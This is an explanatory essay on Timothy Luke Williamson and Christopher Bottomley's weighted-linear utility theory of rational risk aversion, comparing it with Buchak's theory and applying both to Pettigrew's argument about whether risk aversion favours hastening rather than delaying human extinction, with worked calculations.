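# Timothy Luke Williamson on rational risk aversion and the priority of existential risk

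## What is the dispute, and what has Williamson said about it?

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of some other permanent loss of humanity's potential. Philosophers disagree about whether a person who is averse to risk should prioritise reducing it over more immediate causes. For example, a donor with a fixed sum to give might choose between two charities. One protects children from a disease, and the donor can be almost certain that the money will save lives. The other works to prevent catastrophes that could end humanity, such as a meteor strike or biological warfare. A donation to it will probably change nothing, but has a small chance of securing an enormous future. Lara Buchak, a philosopher known for her work on risk, discussed this contrast in the Global Priorities Institute's *Parfit Memorial Lecture* (2019), and noted that both the existential threat and the chance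 of affecting it are hard to estimate.

The dispute is over whether a cautious donor should pick the disease charity. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argued that a moderately risk-averse donor who shares the values of those most worried about extinction should help to bring extinction about. He relied on Buchak's theory of how a rational person takes risk into account. Timothy Luke Williamson and Christopher Bottomley defend a different theory, which may have different implications for what the donor should do.

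### Williamson's career and published work

According to his Columbia University profile page, *Timothy Luke Williamson*, Williamson is an assistant professor of philosophy who works mainly on decision theory, the study of what it means to act rationally in a risky world. He has also worked on free will, religious commitment and the nature of objective value. Before Columbia, he took his PhD at the Australian National University and was then a research fellow at Oxford, at St Cross College and the Global Priorities Institute. Risk was a large part of his doctoral thesis, according to *Tim Williamson and the pursuit of Rationalism at Oxford*, an alumni feature by his old school, TAS. He shares a name with a different philosopher, the logician who held Oxford's Wykeham chair from 2000 to 2023 and whose career is described on the University of Oxford's *Timothy Williamson* page.

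Williamson's main contribution to the theory of risk is *Rational risk-aversion*, a 2024 article written with Bottomley. They hold that no existing theory of rational choice handles risk adequately. Expected utility theory, the standard view, prohibits preferences that they consider reasonable. Buchak's theory permits many of those preferences but violates Betweenness, the axiom that someone indifferent between two gambles is also indifferent to any random mixture of them. They also object that neither theory allows a person's attitude to risk to differ between small and large stakes. They propose a new interpretation of weighted-linear utility theory (WLU), in which the weight of an outcome depends on its probability and on how good or bad it is. The abstract does not mention existential risk.

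None of Williamson's other known publications is about existential risk either. As of June 2026, PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers and their work, listed eight publications under his name. Several concern causal decision theory, the view that people should choose acts by what those acts would cause. The others include an article on intransitive preferences, a commentary on self-control and a book review. There appears to be no later paper, talk or public draft in which he discusses longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are those that secure a long and good future.

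One item on the list does come close. In *On the Offense against Fanaticism*, a short article in the journal *Ethics*, Bottomley and Williamson (2024) reject fanaticism, the view that we must give up guaranteed goods in pursuit of an extremely improbable Utopia. More exactly, a fanatic holds that for any guaranteed good and any probability above zero, some prize is large enough that having that probability of winning it is better than the guaranteed good. They are responding to Wilkinson (2022), *In defence of fanaticism*. In its opening example, which is close to the donor's problem, giving $2,000 to a charity that distributes bednets is certain to prevent one death from malaria. Wilkinson argued that anyone who rejects fanaticism must violate at least one plausible requirement of rationality. Bottomley and Williamson reply that the core premises of this argument are no longer compelling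 once we take seriously the idea that attitudes to risk can vary with the stakes.

To reject fanaticism is to hold that, for at least one guaranteed good, there is a probability so small that no prize offered at that probability would be worth giving up the good for. This does not settle whether existential risk should take priority, because it doesn't specify how small the probability has to be, or whether a donor's chance of helping to avert a catastrophe falls below it. A person could consistently reject fanaticism and still give everything to preventing pandemics.

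The remaining evidence is circumstantial. Williamson worked at an institute where longtermism was a central concern. Teruji Thomas, then a senior research fellow there, called it the main theme of the institute's current research in the talk *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. Pettigrew also thanks a "Tim Williamson" for comments on a draft of the extinction paper. That name could equally refer to the Oxford logician, but Pettigrew probably means the decision theorist, because the same sentence thanks Thomas and Hayden Wilkinson, and Wilkinson separately thanks "Timothy L. Williamson" for comments on the fanaticism article. Pettigrew's acknowledgement does not show what Williamson said about the argument or whether he agreed with it.

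### Expected utility and aversion to risk

Decision theorists treat an action as a gamble, meaning a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities. They give each outcome a number, its utility, for how good it is. Under expected utility theory one multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and chooses the gamble with the highest total. For a gamble with utilities u₁, u₂, … and probabilities p₁, p₂, …, the total is

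EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …

Pettigrew illustrates the theory with a birdwatcher called Sheila, who is choosing between two nature reserves. At Shapwick Heath she is sure to see 49 new species. At Leighton Moss she will see 100 if the migration has not started and none if it has, and she thinks the two equally likely. She cares only about pleasure, and each new species gives her the same amount, so we can count one unit of utility per species. Leighton Moss then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, against 49 for Shapwick Heath, so expected utility theory requires her to go to Leighton Moss. Yet it seems quite reasonable for her to prefer a certain 49 species to a gamble with an even chance of seeing none.

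Economists commonly explain this sort of caution by diminishing returns. On this view, most people would rather have $50 than a coin-flip for $100 because the first $50 is worth more to them than the second. Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, argues that this explanation conflates two kinds of people. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he would rather be sure of something than risk ending up with nothing. Both choose the sure $50, but only Alice has diminishing returns. Sheila is like Bob. Her hundredth species is worth as much to her as her first, so her caution must be about goodness itself.

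A defender of the standard theory can deny that utility measures something independent of Sheila's choices, such as her pleasure. On what Buchak calls the constructivist view, a person's utilities are whatever numbers make sense of her choices, so if Sheila takes the 49, then 100 species cannot have been worth twice as much to her as 50. That choice alone does not refute the constructivist, but Buchak replies that other common patterns of choice do.

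The most famous example comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million, but also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. No assignment of utilities to the three sums yields both preferences, because the first implies that 0.1 × u($5m) + 0.01 × u($0) is greater than 0.11 × u($1m), and the second implies that it is smaller.

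Buchak also draws on a result by Matthew Rabin about what follows if diminishing returns explain people's caution over modest sums. Suppose someone would refuse a coin-flip between losing $100 and gaining $110, however rich or poor she was. Under expected utility theory, she must then also refuse a coin-flip between losing $1,000 and gaining any amount of money, however large, which hardly anyone would do.

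These cases are good evidence that the standard theory misdescribes many people, though a defender of expected utility can still insist that those people are being irrational. In the donor's problem, utility measures goodness itself, and a thousand happy lives may well add a thousand times as much good to the world as one, whatever we think about the value of a second $50. A donor who is cautious about saving lives will therefore usually be cautious in Sheila's way.

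### Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak's own proposal, risk-weighted expected utility theory (REU), adds a third ingredient to probabilities and utilities. This is a risk function r, which turns each probability into a number between 0 and 1 and describes how much a person cares about improvements that she has only some chance of getting. It must be continuous, it must rise as the probability rises, and r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. To value a gamble, put its outcomes in order from worst to best. Start with the utility of the worst, since the chooser will get at least that much whatever happens. Then add each possible step up, multiplied by r of the probability of doing at least that well. With three outcomes the formula is

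REU = u₁ + r(p₂ + p₃)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂)

and longer gambles add further steps in the same way. If r(p) = p, the formula reduces to expected utility. A risk-averse person has a function that sags below that straight line, such as r(p) = p².

Suppose that is Sheila's function. At Shapwick Heath the worst outcome is 49 species, with no possible step up, so the value is 49. At Leighton Moss the worst outcome is 0, with an even chance of a step up of 100, so the value is r(0.5) × 100 = 0.25 × 100 = 25. She should therefore go to Shapwick Heath. Much milder risk aversion would lead her to the same choice, since r(0.5) only has to be below 0.49. Pettigrew points out that r(p) = pᵏ meets this condition when k is just above 1.03.

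Sheila still thinks there is a 50% chance that the migration has started, so she isn't being pessimistic about the birds. But when she evaluates the gamble, she gives the bad outcome a weight of three-quarters and the good outcome a weight of one-quarter, because of how they rank within the gamble.

The same function can also reproduce the choices in Allais's example. Suppose that nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. The formulas then give these values:

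| Gamble | Expected utility | REU with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of $5 million | 0.20 | 0.0200 |
| 11% chance of $1 million | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| $1 million for certain | 1.00 | 1.0000 |

Under both theories, the 10% chance of $5 million is better than the 11% chance of $1 million. The certain $1 million is also better than its alternative, but only under REU.

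Squaring the probability greatly reduces the weight given to long shots. Suppose a donor can choose between a certain benefit of 1 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a much larger benefit, with nothing otherwise. Under expected utility theory, the prize has to be more than 1,000 to be worth the gamble, but with r(p) = p² it has to be more than a million. A donor who follows Buchak's theory will therefore demand far better odds or far bigger prizes than an expected-utility maximiser would. A large enough prize still wins, provided utility has no upper limit, because r gives every positive probability a positive weight.

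### The expected-value case for longtermism

Reducing existential risk could have very large benefits. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Hilary Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley observe that an astronomical number of people could live in the future, and say that the expected number is enormous even on conservative estimates. They add the moral claim that all the consequences of our actions matter, and that how much something matters does not depend on when it happens. Greaves (2019), in *The Case for Longtermism*, extends the point to where it happens. If both claims are right, and we can do something to improve the long-run future, then a very small chance of doing so can have a higher expected value than a guaranteed benefit to people alive today.

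Pettigrew illustrates the scale with an invented example in which the best possible future has ten billion people living extremely happy lives at any one time for a billion years. A donation that slightly reduces the risk of extinction then adds the equivalent of about a billion years of very happy life in expectation. Using the same money to save a hundred young children from a fatal illness with certainty would add around seven thousand years of life. The first figure is more than 100,000 times the second, so it would still be larger even if Pettigrew's estimates were much lower.

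The comparison depends on how we should choose when we are unsure which future our actions will bring about, and a claim about how good those futures would be does not settle that by itself. In Pettigrew's terms, a moral theory of this kind supplies the ends of action and leaves open how to pick the means. A donor can accept that future people matter as much as present ones, and that there may be an astronomical number of them, and still decline to choose by expected value, as Sheila does.

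Whether such a donor should still prioritise existential risk depends on two questions, the first of which is how to weigh risk. In Buchak's theory, an outcome's weight depends on its rank within the gamble, whereas in the theory Williamson and Bottomley defend, it depends on how good or bad the outcome is. That difference could change the recommendation when the outcomes range from a flourishing civilisation to a billion years of misery.

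The other question is whether the donor is averse to acts that achieve nothing or to the world turning out badly. If she wants to avoid acts that achieve nothing, the disease charity looks safe and the existential-risk charity looks like a long shot. If she wants to avoid the world turning out badly, she faces a gamble whichever charity she picks, because saving a child for certain does not make humanity's future any more certain. Giving money to prevent a catastrophe may then be more like buying insurance than buying a lottery ticket.

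## How does weighted-linear utility theory work, and why prefer it to Buchak's theory?

In weighted-linear utility theory (WLU), Sheila's attitude to risk takes the form of a weight function, w, which attaches a positive number to every level of utility. If she is risk-averse, w falls as utility rises, so bad outcomes count for more than good ones, whatever their rank within the gamble. To value a gamble, multiply each outcome's utility by its probability and its weight, add up the results, and divide by the sum of the probabilities times the weights:

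WLU = [p₁w(u₁)u₁ + p₂w(u₂)u₂ + …] / [p₁w(u₁) + p₂w(u₂) + …]

The division makes the result a weighted average. A certain outcome is worth its own utility, because its weight cancels out. If w is the same for every outcome, all the weights cancel and the result is expected utility.

Suppose Sheila's weight function is w(u) = 100/(100 + u), and utility cannot go below zero. Seeing nothing then has a weight of 1, and seeing 100 species has a weight of 0.5. Leighton Moss is worth (0.5 × 0.5 × 100) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 25/0.75, or about 33.3, so she goes to Shapwick Heath for the certain 49. This weight function is only an illustration. The calculations here and in the worked examples below follow from the formula and do not come from Bottomley and Williamson's article.

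### From economics to a theory of rationality

Economists had this formula long before Bottomley and Williamson took it up. According to Peter Fishburn's short survey *Expected utility*, several theorists began around 1980 to weaken an axiom of expected utility theory called independence, because people's preferences often violate it. Independence says that if you prefer one gamble to another, you must still prefer it after mixing both, in the same proportion, with any third gamble. *Multiattribute Nonlinear Utility Theory* credits the new theories to Chew and MacCrimmon, and to Fishburn, whose version also allowed intransitive preferences.

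Chew showed in 1983 which axioms lead to the formula. Lehrer and Wang (2023) explain in *Weighted Utility and Optimism/Pessimism* that the crucial axiom is weak substitution. Suppose you are indifferent between two gambles, and you mix each of them with a third. Independence requires you to remain indifferent whenever the proportions are the same in both mixtures. Under weak substitution, you may have to adjust one of the proportions to stay indifferent, but the same adjustment must work whatever the third gamble is.

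Bottomley and Williamson describe their contribution as a new normative interpretation of the theory. In an older interpretation, Lehrer and Wang treat a falling weight function as pessimism, meaning that the chooser overestimates the chances of low prizes relative to high ones. That may describe many people well, but overestimating a probability is a mistake, and one that a person ought to correct. For WLU to be a theory of rational choice, Sheila has to be right about the odds and still be entitled to give bad outcomes more weight.

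Fishburn's *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory* (1988) already discussed what is wrong with expected utility as an account of rational preference. Bottomley and Williamson regard Betweenness as a compelling constraint on rational choice and complain that philosophers have overlooked it.

### Betweenness

WLU satisfies Betweenness, and the proof takes two lines. Write N for the top of the fraction and D for the bottom, and suppose gambles A and B are both worth v:

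N(A) = v × D(A) and N(B) = v × D(B).

A mixture that yields A with probability q, and otherwise B, is worth [qN(A) + (1−q)N(B)] / [qD(A) + (1−q)D(B)] = v.

If A and B have different values, the same calculation puts the mixture somewhere between them.

Buchak's theory does not have this property. With r(p) = p², Sheila values a 50% chance of 100 at 25, the same as a certain 25. If a fair coin decides which of the two she gets, she has a 25% chance of nothing, a 50% chance of 25 and a 25% chance of 100. She values this mixture at r(0.75) × 25 + r(0.25) × 75 = 14.0625 + 4.6875 = 18.75, so she would rather have 19 for certain than toss the coin. It is hard to see what she is protecting herself against, since both sides of the coin lead to something she values at 25.

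The Allais choices show the difference between the theories more clearly. The table uses the same utilities as before (0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million) and gives those outcomes WLU weights of 1, 0.15 and 0.09.

| Gamble | REU with r(p) = p² | WLU |
|---|---|---|
| 10-in-11 chance of $5 million | 1.6529 | 0.9474 |
| $1 million for certain | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million | 0.9901 | 0.9934 |
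| 10% chance of $5 million | 0.0200 | 0.0198 |
| 11% chance of $1 million | 0.0121 | 0.0182 |

Both theories yield the popular pair of choices, but in different ways. The gamble in the third row amounts to an 89% chance of $1 million and an 11% chance of playing the gamble in the first row. On Buchak's theory, with these numbers, Sheila thinks the first-row gamble is much better than $1 million, yet she prefers $1 million for certain to the third-row gamble. On WLU, she thinks the first-row gamble is slightly worse than $1 million, so it makes sense that she prefers the certain $1 million to the third-row gamble.

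The weights here decline steeply, since getting nothing has about eleven times the weight of getting $5 million. A gentler decline would be enough if $5 million were less than twice as good as $1 million.

A defender of Buchak's theory can reply that, on her account, the chooser assesses a gamble as a whole. Buchak holds that her theory explains what it takes to be good at pursuing one's ends better than expected utility theory does. The certain 25 is attractive because it guarantees something, and the other option because it offers an even chance of 100. The mixture removes the guarantee and halves the chance of 100. Before the coin lands, Sheila faces a range of outcomes that neither option had, and she may dislike that range even though she will be content with whichever option she gets.

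This reply is stronger than it looks, because the argument from the coin threatens WLU too. In the last two rows of the table, WLU implies that Sheila prefers $1 million to a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million, but that if she has only an 11% chance of getting to choose, she would rather commit in advance to the $5 million gamble. If the 11% chance comes up, she will wish she had chosen the other option. If it is irrational, once the coin has landed, to care about what might have happened, then violating independence is irrational too, and we should go back to expected utility theory.

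Someone who accepts Betweenness but rejects independence therefore has to explain why the two cases differ. One could answer that a coin flip between two equally good options adds no risk worth caring about, whereas Sheila has every reason to care about an 89% chance of getting nothing. I see no contradiction in that answer, but it shifts the argument from what she will think later to what counts as a risk now, which is the question Buchak's defenders wanted to argue about.

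Chew and Epstein's *A Unifying Approach to Axiomatic Non-expected Utility Theories* (1989) shows why a theorist cannot simply combine the two approaches. It represents every gamble over three fixed outcomes as a point in a triangle, with a mixture of two gambles lying on the straight line between them. Betweenness means that lines joining equally good gambles are straight. These lines are parallel in expected utility theory, while in WLU they fan out from a single point outside the triangle. In rank-dependent theories, which include Buchak's, they generally curve. Expected utility theory is the only rank-dependent theory that satisfies betweenness.

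People often violate Betweenness in experiments, as Camerer and Ho found in *Violations of the betweenness axiom and nonlinearity in probability* (1994). This does not refute a theory of how people ought to choose. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), which mistakenly lists WLU among the rank-dependent theories, makes the general point that decision theories are better seen as normative idealisations than as descriptions of behaviour. But a defender of WLU can't dismiss the experiments altogether, because part of the case against expected utility theory is that many sensible people make the Allais choices. If popularity counts in favour of those choices, it should also count for something in favour of choices that violate Betweenness. It matters more whether people would stand by a choice once they saw what it committed them to, and we can't learn that by counting violations.

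### Small and large stakes

Neither expected utility theory nor Buchak's theory is sensitive to the stakes, as Williamson and Bottomley complain, because multiplying every utility in a gamble by 100 simply multiplies the gamble's value by 100. A 50% chance of a prize is therefore always worth the same fraction of the prize. In WLU the fraction can change, as it does with w(u) = 100/(100 + u):

| Prize, with a 50% chance of winning it | Expected utility | REU with r(p) = p² | WLU |
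|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4975 |
| 100 | 50 | 25 | 33.3 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 98.0 |

Someone with this weight function is almost risk-neutral about a gamble for 1 and extremely cautious about a gamble for 10,000. There is some evidence that people also become more cautious as the stakes rise, though perhaps not this sharply. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* describes experiments by Holt and Laury in which people playing for real money were more risk-averse when the stakes were high. But diminishing returns from money could explain some of the effect.

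In the argument for WLU, Betweenness counts against Buchak's theory but not against Gul's theory of disappointment aversion, while stakes-sensitivity counts against both. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) lists Gul's theory as one that satisfies Betweenness. Gul's theory gives extra weight to outcomes that fall short of the gamble's overall value. That extra weight is a fixed multiple, so if utility measures goodness, the theory treats small and large stakes alike.

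Expected utility theorists can also get stakes-sensitivity. Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, discusses a version of their theory in which the utility that guides choice rises more and more slowly as outcomes get better, even when goodness itself has no diminishing returns. WLU with the weight function in the table ranks gambles exactly as this theory would if a good of size u had a choice-guiding utility of u/(100 + u). This is because w(u) × u always equals 100 × (1 − w(u)), so a gamble's WLU depends only on its average weight. A person with this weight function could therefore never make the Allais choices. Other weight functions do permit them, as the earlier table shows, but no version of expected utility theory can. Since both theories can accommodate stakes-sensitivity, the case for WLU over expected utility depends on whether the Allais choices are rational.

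### Tiny chances of vast goods

If w(u) = 100/(100 + u), a gamble that gives a prize x with probability p and otherwise nothing is worth 100px / (100 + (1 − p)x). As x grows, this value approaches 100p/(1 − p) from below, so a 0.1% chance of any prize, however large, is worth at most about 0.1. Under expected utility theory, a 0.1% chance of a billion is worth a million.

The result is very different with some other weight functions, such as w(u) = 10/√(100 + u), which also starts at 1 and falls towards zero, but more slowly. A 0.1% chance of a million is now worth about 10, a 0.1% chance of 100 million about 100, and a 0.1% chance of 10 billion about 1,000, and the value keeps growing without limit. The results differ because w(u) × u has no ceiling here. When it has one, there is a limit to what any small chance can be worth, but without one, a small chance of a large enough prize is worth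 more than any sure gain. WLU allows both kinds of weight function, so the theory alone does not determine whether tiny chances of vast goods should dominate our choices. Within WLU, Bottomley and Williamson's rejection of fanaticism requires a weight function for which w(u) × u has a ceiling.

Either choice has a drawback. Nick Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory with transitive preferences must be either reckless or timid. Recklessness is nearly the same as fanaticism. A timid theory implies that, in some cases, no increase in a prize can make up for a slight fall in its probability. The first weight function above is timid. Under it, a 10% chance of 100,000 is worth about 11.1, but a 9.9% chance of any prize, however large, is worth less than 11.

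Beckstead and Thomas argue against timidity by imagining a raffle that gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Someone offers to change it so that a winning ticket has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 1% chance of saving 999. That seems a clear improvement. Each further offer multiplies the larger number by ten and reduces the smaller by one. After a thousand such changes, the raffle gives a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of lives and otherwise saves no one. If every change was an improvement, the final raffle must be better than the first, but a timid theory has to deny this for some raffle of this kind.

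They also object that timid theories make our choices depend on distant events that we cannot affect. With the first weight function, for example, a 50% chance of adding 100 units of good is worth 33.3 units if the world would otherwise contain nothing of value. If a remote galaxy already contains 10,000 units, the same chance adds about 49.75. In Buchak's theory, a fixed amount of good elsewhere doesn't affect how the options compare.

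### The limit set by stochastic dominance

A weight function that falls too steeply violates stochastic dominance, the principle that improving one of a gamble's possible outcomes, with the probabilities fixed, never makes the gamble worse. With w(u) = (100/(100 + u))², for example, a 1% chance of 100 is worth about 0.25, but a 1% chance of 900 is worth only about 0.09, because the larger prize has so little weight.

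To find the limit, let L be the worst possible utility, and consider a gamble that yields u with a very small probability ε and otherwise yields L. Subtracting L from the gamble's WLU leaves

ε × w(u) × (u − L) / [(1 − ε) × w(L) + ε × w(u)].

When ε is tiny, the denominator is almost exactly w(L) for any u, so a larger w(u) × (u − L) makes the gamble better. Stochastic dominance therefore requires that this product never fall as u rises. If the weight function is risk-averse, this condition also guarantees that the theory respects stochastic dominance for every other gamble.

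Lehrer and Wang also show that a restriction is needed, by a different argument. They prove that all weighted utility functions agree in favouring one gamble over another only if the first is better in a stricter sense, called likelihood-ratio dominance. This requires that the better an outcome is, the higher its probability under the first gamble relative to the second. Replacing a prize of 100 with a prize of 900 does not meet that standard, because the improved gamble has no chance of paying 100.

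The limit allows little caution about modest stakes when the worst possible outcome is very bad. If L is −1,000,000, then w(100) must be at least 99.99% of w(0), and a 50% chance of 100 is worth at least 49.997. WLU with stochastic dominance also requires someone to accept Rabin's coin-flip between losing $100 and gaining $110 if she values each dollar equally and is more than $2,200 above the worst possible outcome. Someone who follows Buchak's theory with r(p) = p² will refuse it. If a defender of WLU replies that refusing is irrational, then WLU cannot justify the everyday caution that makes many people doubt expected utility theory.

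If utility has no lower bound, the condition must hold however low we set L. For a good outcome u and a better one v, it requires w(v)/w(u) to be at least (u − L)/(v − L). As L falls without limit, that fraction approaches 1, so the weight function w can't decrease as outcomes improve, and nobody who follows WLU can be risk-averse without violating stochastic dominance. If utility has no upper bound either, a parallel argument shows that w can't increase, so WLU reduces to expected utility theory. Risk aversion in WLU thus depends on a limit to how bad things can get. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of such a limit, because additional years of bad life do not seem to become less bad as they accumulate.

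## Does risk aversion favour hastening extinction, as Pettigrew argues?

If humanity survives, our descendants might flourish for a billion years or suffer for a billion years, perhaps as slaves of a small oligarchy. Reducing the risk of extinction usually makes both futures more likely. Pettigrew argues that a moderately risk-averse donor should give more weight to the added chance of misery than to the added chance of happiness, even if the happy future is a hundred times as likely.

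### Pettigrew's model

His model has four possible futures:

| Future | Utility | Probability if the donor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

One unit of utility is a year of extremely happy life. The middling category covers everything from a billion years of mostly mediocre lives to a much shorter period of happy ones. Pettigrew assumes that the worst pain is as bad as the greatest pleasure is good, so the miserable future's utility is the negative of the happy one's.

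The donor can keep her money or give it to one of two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund would use it to lower the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000. The Quiet End Foundation would raise that probability by the same amount, by working towards a peaceful and painless end to humanity. In either case, the probabilities of the other three futures stay in the same proportion to one another.

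Pettigrew's numbers imply the following effects of a donation to the Happy Future Fund, in millions of units:

| Effect of the donation | Expected utility | REU with r(p) = p^1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Happy future more likely | +1,010 | +4.8 |
| Middling future more likely | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| Miserable future more likely | −10.1 | −15.2 |
| Total | about +1,000 | about −9 |

Expected utility theory favours the donation, but on Buchak's theory with this risk function, the donation does harm and the donor should give to the Quiet End Foundation instead. The donor's risk aversion is not extreme. In the birdwatching example, someone with the same risk function would value an even chance of seeing 100 species about as much as seeing 35 for certain.

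The result comes mostly from how little weight the donor gives to a small chance of the best outcome. The happy future has a probability of 10⁻⁵ but a weight of r(10⁻⁵), or about 3.2 × 10⁻⁸, which is about a three-hundredth of its probability. The miserable future has a probability of 10⁻⁷ and a weight of 1 − r(1 − 10⁻⁷), or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is only 1.5 times its probability. The miserable future therefore has nearly five times the weight of the happy one.

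Pettigrew tests the model with other numbers. For r(p) = p^1.5 and anything more risk-averse, the recommendation stays the same whatever the current risk of extinction, including the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 6, and however much a donation can do. It is less secure if the happy future contains goods, such as great art and science, that have no equally bad counterpart in the miserable one. A donor with r(p) = p^1.5 should support the Happy Future Fund if these goods make the happy future more than about 2.5 times as good. The same donor should also support it if the probability of the miserable future is below about 1 in 24 million.

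Pettigrew offers his argument as a challenge to longtermism and does not advise anyone to hasten extinction. He hopes his readers won't redirect their giving. He expects many to conclude that something is wrong with the longtermist's view of what is good or with consequentialism, the view that only the goodness of outcomes matters morally. In the published abstract, he remains agnostic about which conclusion to draw.

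### The same model under weighted-linear utility

The figures in this part come from applying the WLU formula to Pettigrew's numbers, not from his paper or the article by Williamson and Bottomley.

Each of the donor's options is a mixture of extinction and a gamble on survival. The relative probabilities of the other three futures within that gamble are the same for every option. Under any theory that satisfies Betweenness, making the better of two things more likely improves a mixture of them. So the donor only has to ask whether the gamble on survival is worth more than extinction. If it is, she should support the Happy Future Fund, however high the risk of extinction is now and however little her money can change it.

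On Buchak's theory, a donor can prefer extinction and still have reason to make it less likely. Suppose the donor is slightly less risk-averse than before, with r(p) = p^1.4. She then values the gamble on survival at about −300 billion units, so she would prefer certain extinction. Yet a donation to the Happy Future Fund is worth about 1.4 million units to her, so she should pay to make extinction less likely. If the current risk of extinction were above about 22%, she should instead pay to make it more likely. Buchak's defender can again reply that the donor assesses each gamble as a whole, but it is strange to help humanity survive while thinking that it would be better off extinct.

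Under WLU, the gamble on survival is worse than extinction only if the possible misery, after weighting, outweighs the possible happiness. The two futures are equally far from zero and the happy one is 100 times as likely, so the condition is roughly

w(−10¹⁹) / w(10¹⁹) > 100.

Including the middling future raises the threshold slightly, to at most about 111. In Buchak's theory with r(p) = p^1.5, the miserable future gets about 470 times as much weight per unit of probability as the happy one.

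Stochastic dominance caps this ratio. With L again as the worst possible utility, it can be at most

(10¹⁹ − L) / (−10¹⁹ − L).

Suppose the worst possible future is twice as bad as Pettigrew's miserable one, so that L is −2 × 10¹⁹. The ratio can then be at most 3, and even the most risk-averse donor WLU permits should support the Happy Future Fund. The ratio can exceed 100 only if no possible future is more than about 2% worse than the miserable one. But the same misery would be more than 2% worse if it lasted another 21 million years.

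The result changes if the miserable future is more likely than Pettigrew assumes:

| Probability of the miserable future | Ratio of weights needed to favour extinction | WLU rules this out if something can be worse than the miserable future by more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 2% |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 22% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 2 | 200% |

Pettigrew could therefore answer by defending a higher probability for the miserable future. He points out that the lives of livestock have become much worse as their numbers have grown, and that future animals and artificial minds might be treated just as badly. Someone who takes this seriously may doubt that the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one. But the closer the two probabilities are, the less the argument depends on risk aversion. Once the miserable future is clearly more likely than the happy one, expected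 utility theory also favours extinction.

He could instead insist that no future could be worse than the miserable one, in which case stochastic dominance sets no limit on the ratio. But he also considers futures in which humanity spreads beyond Earth and many more beings exist. If such a future went badly, it would contain far more suffering than the miserable future in his model.

His best answer is probably to use the limit as an objection to WLU. It seems odd that how cautious a donor may be about a 1-in-10-million catastrophe should depend on whether something worse is possible, even if she is certain that it won't happen. Buchak's theory doesn't have this feature. The objection is serious, but it doesn't remove the difficulty for Pettigrew, because his argument assumes that Buchak's theory is correct.

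### Whose attitude to risk should count?

So far the donor has relied on her own attitude to risk. Pettigrew also argues that even a risk-neutral donor should hasten extinction, because she is choosing on behalf of other people, most of whom are risk-averse.

He starts from Buchak's Risk Principle, on which, when we choose for another person, we should use that person's attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise assume the most risk-avoidant attitude that is reasonable. Mogensen (2022) retells an example of Buchak's in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*. An acquaintance has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would completely relieve a spasm but cause intense pain if the muscle is pulled. Ice would leave some pain, but not intense pain, in either case. Buchak thinks that if we don't know the acquaintance's attitude to risk, we should use ice unless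 a pulled muscle is very unlikely.

Not every rational attitude is reasonable in Buchak's sense. She suggests that caring five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit. This corresponds to r(0.5) = 1/6, or roughly r(p) = p^2.6, so p^1.5 is well within the limit. Since we do not know the attitudes of future people, Buchak concludes that we should be very cautious in decisions that mainly affect them, such as climate policy.

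Pettigrew agrees that caution should get extra weight. He imagines eight climbers roped together below a dangerous section of a mountain. If the leader falls, everyone will be badly injured. She can't consult the others, but she knows five of the group would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back.

Even so, Pettigrew finds Buchak's principle too strong. He thinks we may take a risk on someone's behalf if there is only a one-in-a-million chance that they would refuse it, and that a government may build nuclear power stations even if a few reasonable people find the danger unacceptable. He proposes that we combine the attitudes of everyone a decision might affect, giving extra weight to the more risk-averse. He applies this only to decisions that could cause harm, so we needn't defer to a cautious companion when choosing a holiday that may be either good or wonderful.

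It isn't clear that this weaker principle supports Pettigrew's conclusion. He suggests, as an illustration, taking a weighted average of people's risk functions. Suppose some people are risk-neutral and everyone else has r(p) = p^1.5. On his numbers, the average favours the Happy Future Fund if the risk-neutral people have more than about 0.9% of the total weight, because their functions give the happy future its full probability. Even if everyone else has r(p) = p^2.6, the threshold is only about 2.3%. So it is not enough for most people to be risk-averse. Pettigrew leaves open how to combine attitudes, and he could use another method, such as taking the median attitude, but he would have to justify it.

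### Respect for other people's attitudes

Mogensen objects that Pettigrew uses other people's attitudes in the wrong place. Suppose Afryea and Beom-seok each have a welfare of 5, and we can toss a coin that will leave one of them with 11 and the other with 0. Both have r(p) = p², so each values the toss at 2.75 and would rather keep the 5. But the toss raises total welfare from 10 to 11 however the coin lands, so someone who cares only about total welfare will toss it, whatever her attitude to risk.

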